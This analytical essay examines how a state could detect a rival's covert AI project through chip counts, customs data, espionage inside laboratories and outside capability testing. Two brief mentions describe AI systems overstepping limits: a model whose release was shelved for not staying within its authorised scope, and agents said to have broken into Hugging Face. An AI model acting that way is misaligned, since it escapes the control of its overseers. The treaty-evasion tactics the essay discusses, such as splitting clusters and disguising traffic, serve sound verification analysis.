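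Epoch is least sure what share of chip smuggling is ever discovered. It assumes between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The low end of that range implies a total eight times larger than the high end does.

Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, published one for 2024. Aqib Zakaria, who also wrote the supply-side count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, extended it to 2025.

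| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

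Customs records provide a more independent check. When goods cross a border, the exporting and importing countries both record them, and the two entries should roughly match. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of servers with the same mix of chips as the Super Micro shipments, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But the servers might be of another kind, or the two customs offices might have classified them differently.

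A sudden rise in trade is harder to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent on a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of these computers may have been bound for China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to buy before a new American rule took effect. By then, Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, the country's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025).

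Individual documents reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips, often bundled into much larger contracts. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, less than 1 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS believes its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

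Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip diversion and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track, but a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him, according to Quartz. The evidence that has come out since supports the official.

The smuggling total is an upper limit on the number of chips a covert project could have obtained through smuggling, and it is probably well above the actual number. Reporters found dozens of vendors, many of whom sold a few dozen chips a month. One of the largest orders that CNAS describes was for 2,400 H100s. Collecting Meridia's 100,000 chips would take more than 40 orders of that size, and each order would add people who know about the buying. A front company like the one in the Super Micro case could collect the chips faster. American officials put a hold on shipments to that company well before the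 public heard of the case, so a government may be able to count smuggled chips sooner than outside researchers can.

### Chips made in China

Huawei chips made and sold in China are harder to count than smuggled chips, which at least appear first in an American company's accounts. They cross no border, so they appear in no customs records, and outsiders have no equivalent of Nvidia's detailed sales reports.

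Estimates of Huawei's chip output differ, even though the chips are sold openly. Epoch AI noted that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 of the Ascend 910 series after that. American officials thought it could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, half the reported target.

The error in counting Huawei's chips is small for now when measured in computing capacity. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to the Hudson Institute, and Huawei's latest model still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Because Huawei depends on foreign suppliers for memory, it is one of the few parts of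 the company's production that foreigners can still watch, at least until Chinese firms make enough of their own.

In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, because Nvidia's legal sales had stopped. If this continues, outsiders will be able to use sales records to count only a shrinking share of China's chips. A Federal Reserve note (2026) already treats figures on China's computing systems as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

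Public estimates of the Chinese total vary widely. Adding Epoch's median for smuggling to the 1.12 million attributed to China gives about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria's supply-side count gives 2.7 million, though he also includes Western chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The next day, a colleague at ChinaTalk estimated how much computing China's AI industry would need and arrived at 2.8 million. The colleague already knew Zakaria's figure and admitted to a good deal of guessing, so the match does little to confirm it. In his article, Zakaria hopes that the American government secretly has a better figure.

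### Tracking 98.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project's figure of 98.5 per cent is conditional on a deal like its Plan A. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The estimate comes from the project's supplement on covert projects. It assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out Plan A. Under those assumptions, the supplement estimates that China would have between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in hidden sites when the deal began (an 80 per cent confidence interval), without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at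 the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at monitored sites, but the supplement's percentages are shares of the world's capacity, not of China's. If China had a tenth of the world's capacity, hiding 1.4 per cent of the world's total would mean hiding 14 per cent of its own. American auditors might then find only 86 per cent of China's chips, which would sound much less reassuring in a treaty debate, although the covert project would be no larger.

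The estimate also depends on conditions that do not exist yet. Epoch's median for smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of the world total, twice the share that Alexander expects to go missing, and its 80 per cent interval spans a factor of 14. Beijing could help find many of those chips if it wanted a deal, but it would have every reason not to if it planned to cheat. A head start of two or three years, instead of one, would presumably let it hide more.

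### Training on many small sites

An observer who counts the missing chips correctly still can't tell from the count how their owner has arranged them. The owner may not need to put them in one building. In distributed training, each site, or node, works on a different part of the training data, and the nodes exchange corrections to the model over the internet. This is slower than training in one data centre because the sites have to send the model to each other. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, and sending it once takes nearly 11 minutes at 25 gigabits per second, a speed faster than almost any home connection. Developers can compress the data or exchange it less often, but this makes training somewhat less efficient.

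MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which an evader could try to get around by building a secret network of nodes that each stay just below it. The treaty forbids this, but an inspector who found one node would see a small, apparently legal group of chips, and its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network.

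MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) studies this loophole with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried. The paper recommends also limiting each unregistered cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Nvidia's older A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100 but can have just as much memory, so the original rule would allow about 50 A100s in one node, while the new one would allow 16. According to the simulation, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many nodes.

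MIRI thinks such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. It would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one. Suppose Meridia had 20,000 nodes and the chance of somebody exposing any one of them in a year was only 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one exposure would be

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86 per cent,

if the exposures were independent. Exposing one node is only a start, since Meridia could deny that it belonged to a network. Inspectors would have to follow its internet traffic to the others, which Meridia could disguise with false traffic and private connections. MIRI expects that they might still find the link. The network would also need hundreds of thousands of chips if its nodes were near the limit, so a thorough search for existing chips at the start of the treaty might leave too few to build it. At present, a million untraced H100-equivalents would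 be enough for more than 60,000 nodes.

Almost all of these safeguards come from the treaty. It makes unregistered clusters suspicious, protects whistleblowers and gives inspectors the right to visit. Without it, Meridia would have no reason to divide its chips into groups of 16. It could put 100,000 H100-equivalents into 20 buildings of 5,000 each, connect them with fast private cables and tell the neighbours they were ordinary data centres. Each would draw about 6.5 megawatts, making it smaller than the data centres that satellites have reliably detected, and a few hundred technicians could probably run them all. Norvia might notice from its accounts that 100,000 chips were missing, but it would probably need one of those technicians to reveal where they were.

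## Human sources and cyber espionage inside laboratories

A technician could tell Norvia where the missing chips were. Someone who worked on the research, or had access to the researchers' messages, could also tell Norvia what the chips were for, how well the resulting model performed and how Meridia planned to use it.

### What outsiders cannot see

A laboratory's research plan is often the earliest evidence of a dangerous project. It may set the date of a training run months before the run starts, and a spy who read it could give his government that much extra warning. Test results come later but are better evidence of how dangerous the model is. Developers have these results before they release a model, and a covert project would never release its model for outsiders to examine.

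Outsiders also struggle to tell how much of the research AI is doing, but insiders can at least estimate it. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, an investigation by the security firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) cite laboratory insiders who said that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code. The insiders expected the share to reach 75 per cent by the end of the year. A foreign agent with the same contacts could have learned this in a few conversations. But writing code is only part of research, so to recognise an intelligence recursion, the agent would also need to know whether AI chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The insiders might disagree about that.

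A rival's intentions are even harder to learn, because many insiders do not know them. An engineer may understand a model better than anyone and have no idea what the government plans to do with it. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, Thomas Mulligan lists foreign leaders' intentions among the things that only human sources can obtain, along with files on computers cut off from all networks. Mulligan is a RAND researcher who used to recruit agents for the CIA, and the views are his own.

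### Agents, whistleblowers, leavers and hackers

An intelligence service can get inside information from a recruited agent, a whistleblower, a former employee or a break-in to the laboratory's network.

| Route | What it can reveal | How fast | How reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited agent | Whatever the agent's job gives access to, plus answers to new questions | Slow to recruit, then perhaps days per report | The service can test the agent over time, but he may invent things or work for the other side |
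| Whistleblower | Usually one alarming matter, sometimes with documents | Only when the person decides to speak | Good on what the person saw, weaker on what it means |
| Former employee | Methods, plans and results up to the last day at work | After the person leaves, and it dates quickly | Well informed, but may want to impress a new employer |
| Network access | Messages, code and test results in bulk | Almost at once, while the access lasts | Genuine records unless the owner planted them, but silent on anything people never wrote down |

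Network access is the fastest method, and it can reveal a lot even if the intruder never reaches a model. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but a government would have been just as interested in the discussions.

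An agent is slower but can answer questions. If Norvia reads in a stolen message that "phase two" starts in March, an agent may be able to find out what phase two is. *US warns China stealing AI secrets* reports that David Shedd, a former acting head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee hearing in June 2026 that China blends cyber espionage, human agents, academic collaboration and commercial investment to acquire technology. The same mixture would also help China check one source against another.

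Former employees can be useful to a rival without becoming spies. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. Soon afterwards he published *Situational Awareness*, which argued that superintelligence might well arrive before the end of the decade. Analysts in Beijing could read it for free. Harris and Harris describe Silicon Valley gossip as "a surprisingly reliable source of information" about what is next in AI, at least for people who know whom to ask.

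Whistleblowers usually address their own government or the press, so a rival state hears from them late, if at all. They also have reason to hesitate. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff suspected of talking to the American government. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* adds that the researchers publicly disputed the circumstances and worried about the effect on employees' ability to discuss AI safety. The dismissals may make their colleagues more careful about what they tell anyone.

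The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose 200 people know what Meridia's covert project is for, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 per cent,

if they decide independently. Within three months it is only about 40 per cent. If Meridia tells just 20 people, the figures fall to 18 and 5 per cent, and the outsider might not be Norvian in any case. A laboratory that hands its research to AI may need fewer people who understand the whole project, so the change that rivals most want to detect could also leave them with fewer people to ask.

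### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, the networking hardware in its supercomputers and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another.

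In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, leaving the trade secret convictions in place, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reasoning that prosecutors had not proved that Ding, while he was copying the files, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

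Ding's seven convictions for trade-secret theft stand, but he is not currently convicted of espionage. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, and he is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*).

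The files would have been very useful to someone trying to build a training supercomputer, but much less useful to someone trying to judge Google's progress. They could have improved a foreign analyst's estimate of how much work Google gets out of its chips, which outsiders otherwise have to assume. But the descriptions of the files mention hardware and the software that runs it, not test results for unreleased models or plans for the next one, so a government with everything Ding took might still have been surprised by Google's next model.

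The case suggests that an insider can operate for a long time. Ding was still working at Google in December 2023, more than a year and a half after the first upload, when he downloaded the material to his own computer. Prosecutors said he also had an intern use his identity card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China.

### The recordings at OpenAI

The second case is still an allegation. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the complaint. OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, though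 he had no authority to attend the meetings there. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

According to the complaint, people in that room often discussed OpenAI's technical progress, capabilities, priorities and dealings with governments. In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI in September (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the recordings total over 160 hours and that at least one captured a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

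It is unclear who the recordings were for, if anyone. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to return home and join a Saudi AI initiative, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. In an October filing, they left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers deny he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer.

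The government's position has also shifted. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that in mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work on behalf of another state. A week later they said they had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

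OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A foreign government could not build OpenAI's models from recordings like these, but it could learn how far the executives thought they had got, what they planned next and perhaps what they were telling other governments. That would make the recordings almost the opposite of Ding's files, although prosecutors believe many of the recorded conversations also touched on trade secrets.

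This case involves neither China nor a hacking team, and even a state without its own frontier laboratory might want such recordings. Saudi officials have used an insider at an American technology company before. In 2022 Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was convicted of spying for officials who wanted to identify critics of the kingdom.

### How well laboratories protect themselves

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of laboratory security, each defined by the attackers a laboratory could probably keep out. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 2 against professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 covers criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A laboratory at level 4 could withstand most operations by the leading state services, and one at level 5 could withstand even their top-priority operations.

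The scale measures protection against the theft of weights, but a spy may need much less than the weights to track a laboratory's progress. A laboratory could guard its weights well enough to deserve a high rating and still be fairly easy to monitor if it discusses its models' test scores in messages that hundreds of employees can read.

In April 2025, Harris and Harris concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier laboratories. They had interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former state hackers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher reported a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Most laboratories had improved their security somewhat by 2025,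 but Harris and Harris did not think the improvements were enough to stop Chinese operations.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because many of the witnesses are anonymous, Harris and Harris redacted parts of the text, and people unhappy with their employer's security are more likely to talk to investigators. Harris and Harris are also arguing for a large government programme to protect AI. Their conclusion may still be right, because one cooperative employee in each laboratory would count as penetration, even if that employee knew nothing about the most sensitive work.

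DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. If those agencies do not know what China has taken, they can only guess how much Beijing knows about American progress.

The Alfozan case gives some idea of OpenAI's defences in September 2026. OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check within days, which is much better than a year and a half. It then used its own AI models to work out who had planted it. But if the prosecutors are right, Alfozan had already recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks, and a government that received the recordings would have had most of what it wanted before OpenAI found the device.

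Laboratories could try to reduce the risk by excluding Chinese nationals. If two of a laboratory's 500 Chinese researchers were passing information to Beijing, excluding all 500 would remove 498 innocent people and do nothing about a disloyal American or Saudi. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at the June hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

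### Whether China is harder to penetrate

Arnold argued in his AI Frontiers commentary that Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. Harris and Harris add that American agencies cannot freely spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies can, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does.

The surprise over DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 fits this view. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, which inferred that American intelligence had not gone beyond initial research to warn of DeepSeek's achievement. This is some evidence of poor access, though an agency can also have a good source and fail to use the information he provides. Mulligan suspects this would happen often with AI, because an officer who has never heard of a technique will not realise that a remark about it is worth reporting. He wants all officers who handle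 human sources to learn the basics of AI.

The public record probably exaggerates the difference between the two countries' success at spying. American prosecutors publish indictments, and American companies talk to reporters. If the CIA had an excellent source in a Chinese laboratory, it would say nothing, and China might not announce it even after catching the source. Even if the two countries were equally successful, we would still read mostly about American victims.

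China's limits on travel support the same conclusion as Arnold. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Beijing evidently believes that its researchers know secrets that foreigners could obtain. Keeping researchers at home makes them harder to recruit, since a foreign intelligence officer can meet them much more safely at a conference in California than in a Chinese city full of cameras. The authorities also worried that Washington might detain the travellers, so secrecy only partly explains the limits.

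Chinese companies, however, reveal a lot by publishing. When a company releases a model's weights, American analysts can test the model and often read a technical paper on how it was trained. Getting the equivalent from OpenAI would require theft. But the company chooses what to publish and when. Many American officials seem to have had no warning of how good DeepSeek's R1 was until the company released it openly. An open model shows the minimum a company can do, but not what it has kept back. A company could also stop publishing when its work became dangerous, though analysts could treat its silence as a clue.

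The United States is probably the easier target today, at least where private companies do the research. A secret government project would probably be better guarded. A Chinese analyst with good sources inside OpenAI could find that the most important researchers had left to join such a project, where he had no sources.

### The same access serves monitoring and theft

Suppose Norvia only wants to be sure that Meridia is not close to an intelligence recursion. A summary of test results would help, and Norvia would learn little from it about how Meridia trained the model. But Meridia could have falsified the summary, so Norvia would rather see the training logs and code, from which it could also learn the methods. Norvia would learn the most about the model's abilities from the weights, because it could run and test the model for as long as it liked, but it would then also have the model itself.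 Better evidence of a rival's progress is generally also more useful for copying its work. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project supplied both evidence of the project's progress and information useful for copying its work.

National security professionals described to Harris and Harris how observation could turn into theft and sabotage. In their scenario, Chinese spies learn that an American laboratory is getting close to superintelligence. They use the same access to steal what China needs to reproduce the work and to begin sabotaging the laboratory in ways that are hard to trace. They pass the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish, allowing China to overtake the Americans. The scenario is hypothetical, but a laboratory's security staff could not safely assume that an intruder had come only to observe.

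A spy cannot prove that he will report only the test scores and not steal the algorithms, so even a laboratory with nothing to hide from its rival would have to shut him out. The confidential checks that Baker and his colleagues want for AI agreements would be designed to reveal the scores without exposing the algorithms, which espionage cannot guarantee.

Theft may also calm a rival. If Norvia can copy Meridia's model soon after Meridia trains it, and has enough chips to run the copy, Norvia has less reason to fear domination and less reason to attack. But Meridia would have spent billions to equip its rival. It would probably then protect its next project much better, and Norvia could no longer monitor that project or steal from it.

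### Why human sources might matter more

Mulligan expects AI to make human sources more valuable, for three reasons. First, AI will make satellite images, intercepts and other technical intelligence cheap enough for almost every state to collect, so a good agent will be one of the few advantages left. Second, AI will produce many convincing fakes. He imagines a country that generates ten false phone calls for every genuine one. An eavesdropper who could not tell them apart would pick a genuine call about one time in 11, but an agent might know which calls really took place. Third, if AI makes electronic messages easy to forge or decrypt, people will still be able to pass information by hand.

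Mulligan thinks laboratories may offer unusual openings for recruitment because many people who work on AI have doubts about it. Some might help the United States beat China, while others consider that rivalry trivial compared with the danger AI poses to everyone. He would tell the second group that only the United States can ensure AI develops safely. It is unclear how well this argument would work on a Chinese researcher, especially one who had read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

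Mulligan's argument is about the value of one more agent, but he expects agents to become harder to find in some respects. Cheap cameras, face recognition and small drones will let a security service follow every foreign officer it suspects, and software will pick out meetings that human watchers would have missed. He also accepts that human intelligence is worth less overall if fewer people have access to the secrets. Norvia could value an agent in Meridia's laboratory more than all its satellites but still be unable to recruit one.

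### Planted and invented reports

People who offer secrets are sometimes lying. A fabricator makes up information, usually for money. A dangle is a false volunteer whom the other side's security service sends to be recruited. Lying convincingly used to take a rare talent for storytelling, and forging photographs or documents generally required an intelligence service's help. Mulligan points out that AI now lets anyone do both, and can keep an invented career consistent from one meeting to the next.

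Fabricators and dangles tend to mislead in different directions. A fabricator gets paid for exciting news, so he is likely to describe a secret breakthrough, and a service that believes him may attack a harmless project. A state that fears sabotage wants its rival to relax, so its dangle will report delays, bad results and quarrelling managers. A service that believes those reports may let a dangerous project finish.

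Even a small suspicion of deceit can make a report that a site is harmless much less reassuring. Suppose one of the sites that Norvia's analysts have flagged has a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, and an agent there says it is harmless. An honest agent would fail to recognise a dangerous project 10 per cent of the time and wrongly call a harmless one dangerous 5 per cent of the time. If Norvia is certain that he is honest, the chance of danger falls to about 2 per cent. If there is a one-in-five chance that Meridia controls him and would have him call the site harmless regardless, it falls only to about 5 per cent. Leaders who thought domination 30 times as bad as a conflict would attack if the chance of danger were above 3.3 per cent, so they would hold back in the first case and attack in the second.

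Stolen files can be used to deceive in the same way. A laboratory that discovers an intruder can leave him connected and feed him false test results, and if it has also caught an agent, it can make the agent's reports match those results. Norvia can protect itself to some extent by checking this intelligence against evidence that is expensive to fake, such as the heat from a hall full of chips. This would expose an agent who said that a busy data centre stood empty, but not one who said that the chips were serving chatbot customers when they were training a new model, since the building would look much the same either way.

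## Judging use and capability from outside

Suppose Norvia knows where Meridia's countryside data centre is and has a good estimate that it holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, but has no agent inside. Norvia still has to find out who is using the chips, what they are using them for and how well the work is going.

Even the chips' user may be hard to identify, because the owner can rent them out and change tenants without moving a machine. A government can face a similar problem at home. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee spent seven months studying American companies' use of Chinese AI models. They had access to company documents and classified briefings, which is much more information than a foreign agency gets from images of a building's roof. They still found that much of this use is hard to track, since a company can download a model, adapt it and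 rename it.

### What the chips are doing

Several signs detectable from outside might help Norvia tell whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or running research agents (copies of a model that do AI research).

| Trace | What it might show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Power from second to second | In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and pause together, so the power draw jumps | Batteries can smooth the jumps, and satellites pass too rarely to catch them |
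| Power over the day | Customers ask fewer questions at night | The owner can use the idle chips for training or research |
| Internet traffic | A chatbot service has many outside users, while training and research may need few outside connections | A cloud company can send everyone's encrypted traffic through the same gateways |
| Network equipment | Large training runs need very fast links between chips | Large models need fast links to serve customers too, and the equipment is indoors |
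| Contracts and job advertisements | Who rents the site and what staff they want | A covert project would not publish any |

This is mostly reasoning from how the machines work. There is little public evidence that an agency could do any of it reliably from abroad.

The volume of internet traffic is less revealing than one might expect. Suppose every chip at the site is writing answers for customers at 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, and each token takes up four bytes. The site then sends out

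100,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 400 megabytes per second,

or 3.2 gigabits, which one fast connection could carry. Images and video would need far more. For text, Norvia would learn more from the number of separate users than from the amount of data, and for that it would probably have to get inside the network.

Training has also become harder to distinguish from serving customers. The clearest power signature comes from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In post-training, developers improve the model, often by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the successes. Those attempts use much the same kind of computation as answering customers. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing falls from 67 per cent in early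 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training's share rises from about 5 to 55 per cent. An observer who looked only for the power signature of pre-training could therefore miss most of the training.

Research agents are probably the hardest use to recognise, since a chip works the same way whether a query comes from a customer or another copy of the model. If Norvia knew how many people used Meridia's chatbot, it could estimate how many chips they needed and subtract that from Meridia's total to see how many were left for other uses. But a company with efficient software might need only a third as many chips for its users as Norvia assumed, and Norvia would then underestimate the number left for research.

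### Testing a released model

Outsiders can measure a model once it is released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, soon after the Chinese company published the model's weights. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI treats models as students and test problems as exam questions. Each model *i* gets a capability level *θᵢ* and each problem *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

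*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

A computer finds the values that best fit the results, here from 35 models and 16 sets of problems. On CAISI's capability scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a problem about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time. CAISI then converts the gap into months by finding when American models reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

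A model's performance can vary a lot between tasks, which a single score doesn't show. DeepSeek's model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one set of competition mathematics problems, by 97 per cent to 92, but lost 44 to 60 on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages. Norvia would care more about the second result if it were worried about automated research.

The same model can also look two months behind or eight, depending on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its technical paper, V4 Pro roughly matched American models released two months earlier, although the paper concedes a gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI works for a rival government, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included unpublished problems, which a developer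 cannot easily train for. I therefore expect its eight-month figure to be closer to the truth for general ability.

UK AISI, a British government institute, found a somewhat smaller gap for cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole company networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

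Broader comparisons give similar figures. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Qian notes that China also consistently trails on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Headlines can still suggest opposite trends. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (Business Times, 2026) reported in October that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3 per cent. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months. The 3 per cent is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench. Analysts cannot convert it into months without knowing how fast scores on that benchmark rise. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

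Hurried tests leave more doubt. In July 2026 the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were available. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The evidence that it trailed the leading American models was much firmer. On 41 flaws in the software behind Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

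That reading soon came into question. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, by September an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The committee concludes that analysts can no longer assume China is safely six months behind in cyber capabilities. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier, and a five-month gap is within the range UK AISI had already measured. The American developer also has a commercial interest in how Washington sees its Chinese competitors.

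### Models that outsiders cannot test

CAISI's eight-month gap is between released models, and either country may have better ones it has not released. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A Chinese analyst who tested every model OpenAI had released would have measured GPT-6 Astra but learned little about its successor. He would at least have known from the news that the successor existed, but he would not have known that about a covert project.

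If developers release their models eventually, the effect of the delay is easy to calculate:

true gap = measured gap − Chinese delay + American delay.

Suppose the measured gap is eight months, and Chinese companies hold their models back for four months before release while American companies wait two. The true gap is then six months. If the Chinese delay were ten months, China would already have caught up. Chinese companies that depend on attracting users probably do not wait that long, but a military laboratory might never release anything.

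A released model sets only a lower limit on estimates of its developer's capability. Even this evidence may become scarcer, because Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese releases suddenly stopped, American analysts would have to decide whether the cause was a breakthrough, a security rule or a company's decision to start charging for its models.

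### Distillation

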